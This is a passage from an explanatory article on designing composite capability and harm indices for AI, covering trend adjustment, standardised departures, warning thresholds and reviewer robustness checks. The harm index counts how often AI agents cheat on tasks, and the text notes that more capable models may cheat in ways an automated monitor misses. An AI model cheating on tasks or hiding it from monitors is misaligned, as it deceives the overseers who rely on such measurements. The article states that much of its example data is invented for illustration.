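| Harm index | 2.8 | −1.0 | 2.2 | −0.3 | −2.9 | −6.0 |

The capability index had its fastest growth in the last quarter, and the harm index had its steepest fall.

Adding the two together would be wrong even with perfect weights, because expected damage is closer to a product than a sum of the number of tasks, the share in which agents cheat and the average loss when they do. Cheating fell by just over half, from 15% to 7.1%. But if better models led companies to give agents twice as many tasks, and the average loss rose by 50%, expected damage would still rise by 42%.

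The measured rate of cheating may also fall because more capable models find ways to cheat that are harder to detect. AISI, the British institute behind the warning about capability, counts cheating with an automated monitor and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If the harm index improves while capability is rising sharply, that is a reason to check the tests by hand before trusting the improvement.

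### When the trend decides the signal

Chips, revenue and both test scores rose in every quarter. The capability index therefore grew by an average of 9.4 a quarter before adjustment, and its published growth depends mostly on the reference trend. The makers assumed a trend of 5% a quarter, but they could have chosen a different series.

The table shows the two-quarter rise in the capability index with three reference trends. The threshold is still 12%.

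| Reference trend, per quarter | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 10.5% | 0 |
| 5% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 15.0% | 2 |
| 7% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 16.8% | 19.7% | 4 |

The same data can produce zero, two or four warnings. With a reference trend of 7%, even the slow growth of late 2025 would have triggered a warning.

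The choice of unit has a similar effect. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If chip sales grew at those rates, their average quarterly change would be 37.7% measured in agent capacity and 23.8% measured in computing power. Unless the index's makers recalculated the trend adjustment, switching from computing power to agent capacity would add 1.5 points a quarter to the capability index.

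To avoid this, the makers can subtract each component's average change from its current change and divide the result by the standard deviation of its changes. A component growing at its average pace then contributes zero, whatever its pace or unit.

| Departure from trend, in standard deviations | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | −0.84 | −0.26 | −0.79 | −0.26 | +0.27 | +1.86 |
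| Chips | +0.03 | +0.66 | −1.45 | +0.90 | −0.98 | +0.85 |
| Revenue | −0.32 | +0.61 | −1.91 | +0.57 | +0.55 | +0.50 |
| Hard test | −0.24 | −1.46 | +0.57 | −0.65 | +1.38 | +0.41 |
| Capability index | −0.31 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.12 | +0.66 | +0.74 |
| Cheating | +0.65 | −0.34 | +1.14 | +0.16 | +0.16 | −1.77 |
| Incidents | +1.34 | +0.29 | +0.54 | +0.18 | −1.28 | −1.08 |
| Harm index | +1.00 | −0.03 | +0.84 | +0.17 | −0.56 | −1.42 |

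The capability index is the average of the hard test and the spending group. The harm index is the average of its two components.

The old threshold of 12% no longer applies, so suppose the new rule is to warn when an index averages more than +0.5 over two quarters. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd quarter. This matters for chips because Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown in chip sales are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The capability index averages +0.70 in the last two quarters, so it gives a warning. The harm index also gives a warning in the second quarter of 2026, but its average of +0.505 barely passes the threshold. Cheating was still falling at the time, but more slowly than usual.

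Arithmetically, this is still a trend adjustment, and it always makes the average zero. The makers no longer have to choose an outside series, but they must choose how many past quarters to average. If capability kept rising by eight points a quarter, eight would gradually become the new trend and the warning would lapse, even though models were still improving faster than in 2025. A regulator would therefore also need to watch the level of capability.

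### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by leaving out one component at a time and rescaling the other factors so that they still sum to one, as The Conference Board does when data for a component are missing.

| Capability index, average of the last two quarters | |
|---|---|
| All components | +0.70 |
| Without capability | +0.56 |
| Without the hard test | +0.51 |
| Without chips | +0.85 |
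| Without revenue | +0.70 |

The capability index still gives a warning when any one component is left out, but only barely when that component is the hard test. The warning therefore relies on the hard-test component, which switched from one test to another halfway through those two quarters, so the reviewer should look closely at that switch.

The next check is to vary the weights. Over the last two quarters, the spending group averages +0.51 and the hard test +0.89, so no division of the weight between them would cancel the warning. Weighting all four components equally gives +0.61. If the other three components are weighted equally, the warning disappears only when chips get more than about 37% of the total weight. Few people would defend giving chips that much, so a dispute over the weights would not change the result.

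The diffusion index depends on what counts as a rising component. In the original index, five of the six components rose in every quarter and the sixth, cheating, always fell. Under The Conference Board's counting rule, the diffusion index is therefore 83 in all six quarters, and the requirement that half of the components be rising never blocks a warning. It is more informative to count a component as rising only when it grows faster than its own average. The six readings for the capability index are then 25, 50, 25, 50, 75 and 100. All four of its components grew faster than their averages in the last quarter, which supports the warning.

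The composite does less well against single series. Epoch's capability measure alone would have crossed +0.5 in the same quarter, and revenue would have crossed it a quarter earlier, at +0.56. Most of the revenue figures are invented, so this isn't evidence that revenue leads. But a reviewer should ask for the same comparison with real data, and the index's makers should name the competing series in advance, since one of several series will usually beat the composite by luck. Once the target has a few years of history, the reviewer can also use Auerbach's test to see whether the index improves on forecasts from past incident counts. Until then, nobody can calculate how often the index's warnings are right.

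Before the data arrive, the makers should also record the whole rule, including the factors, groups and threshold, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project.

Without such a record, new data can change the standard the makers use to judge that data. The departures in the example use averages and standard deviations that include the last quarter. With six observations, no departure calculated this way can exceed 5/√6, or 2.04 standard deviations, however extreme the event. If the makers had fixed the averages and standard deviations at the end of the third quarter, the capability index would have been +1.30 in the fourth quarter instead of +0.74, and the harm index would have been −2.57 instead of −1.42.

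The threshold needs the same protection. In this example, it was set at +0.5 after all the readings were known. At +0.45, the harm index would have given its first warning two quarters earlier, at the end of 2025. At +0.55, the harm index would have given no warning, and at +0.75, neither index would have given one.
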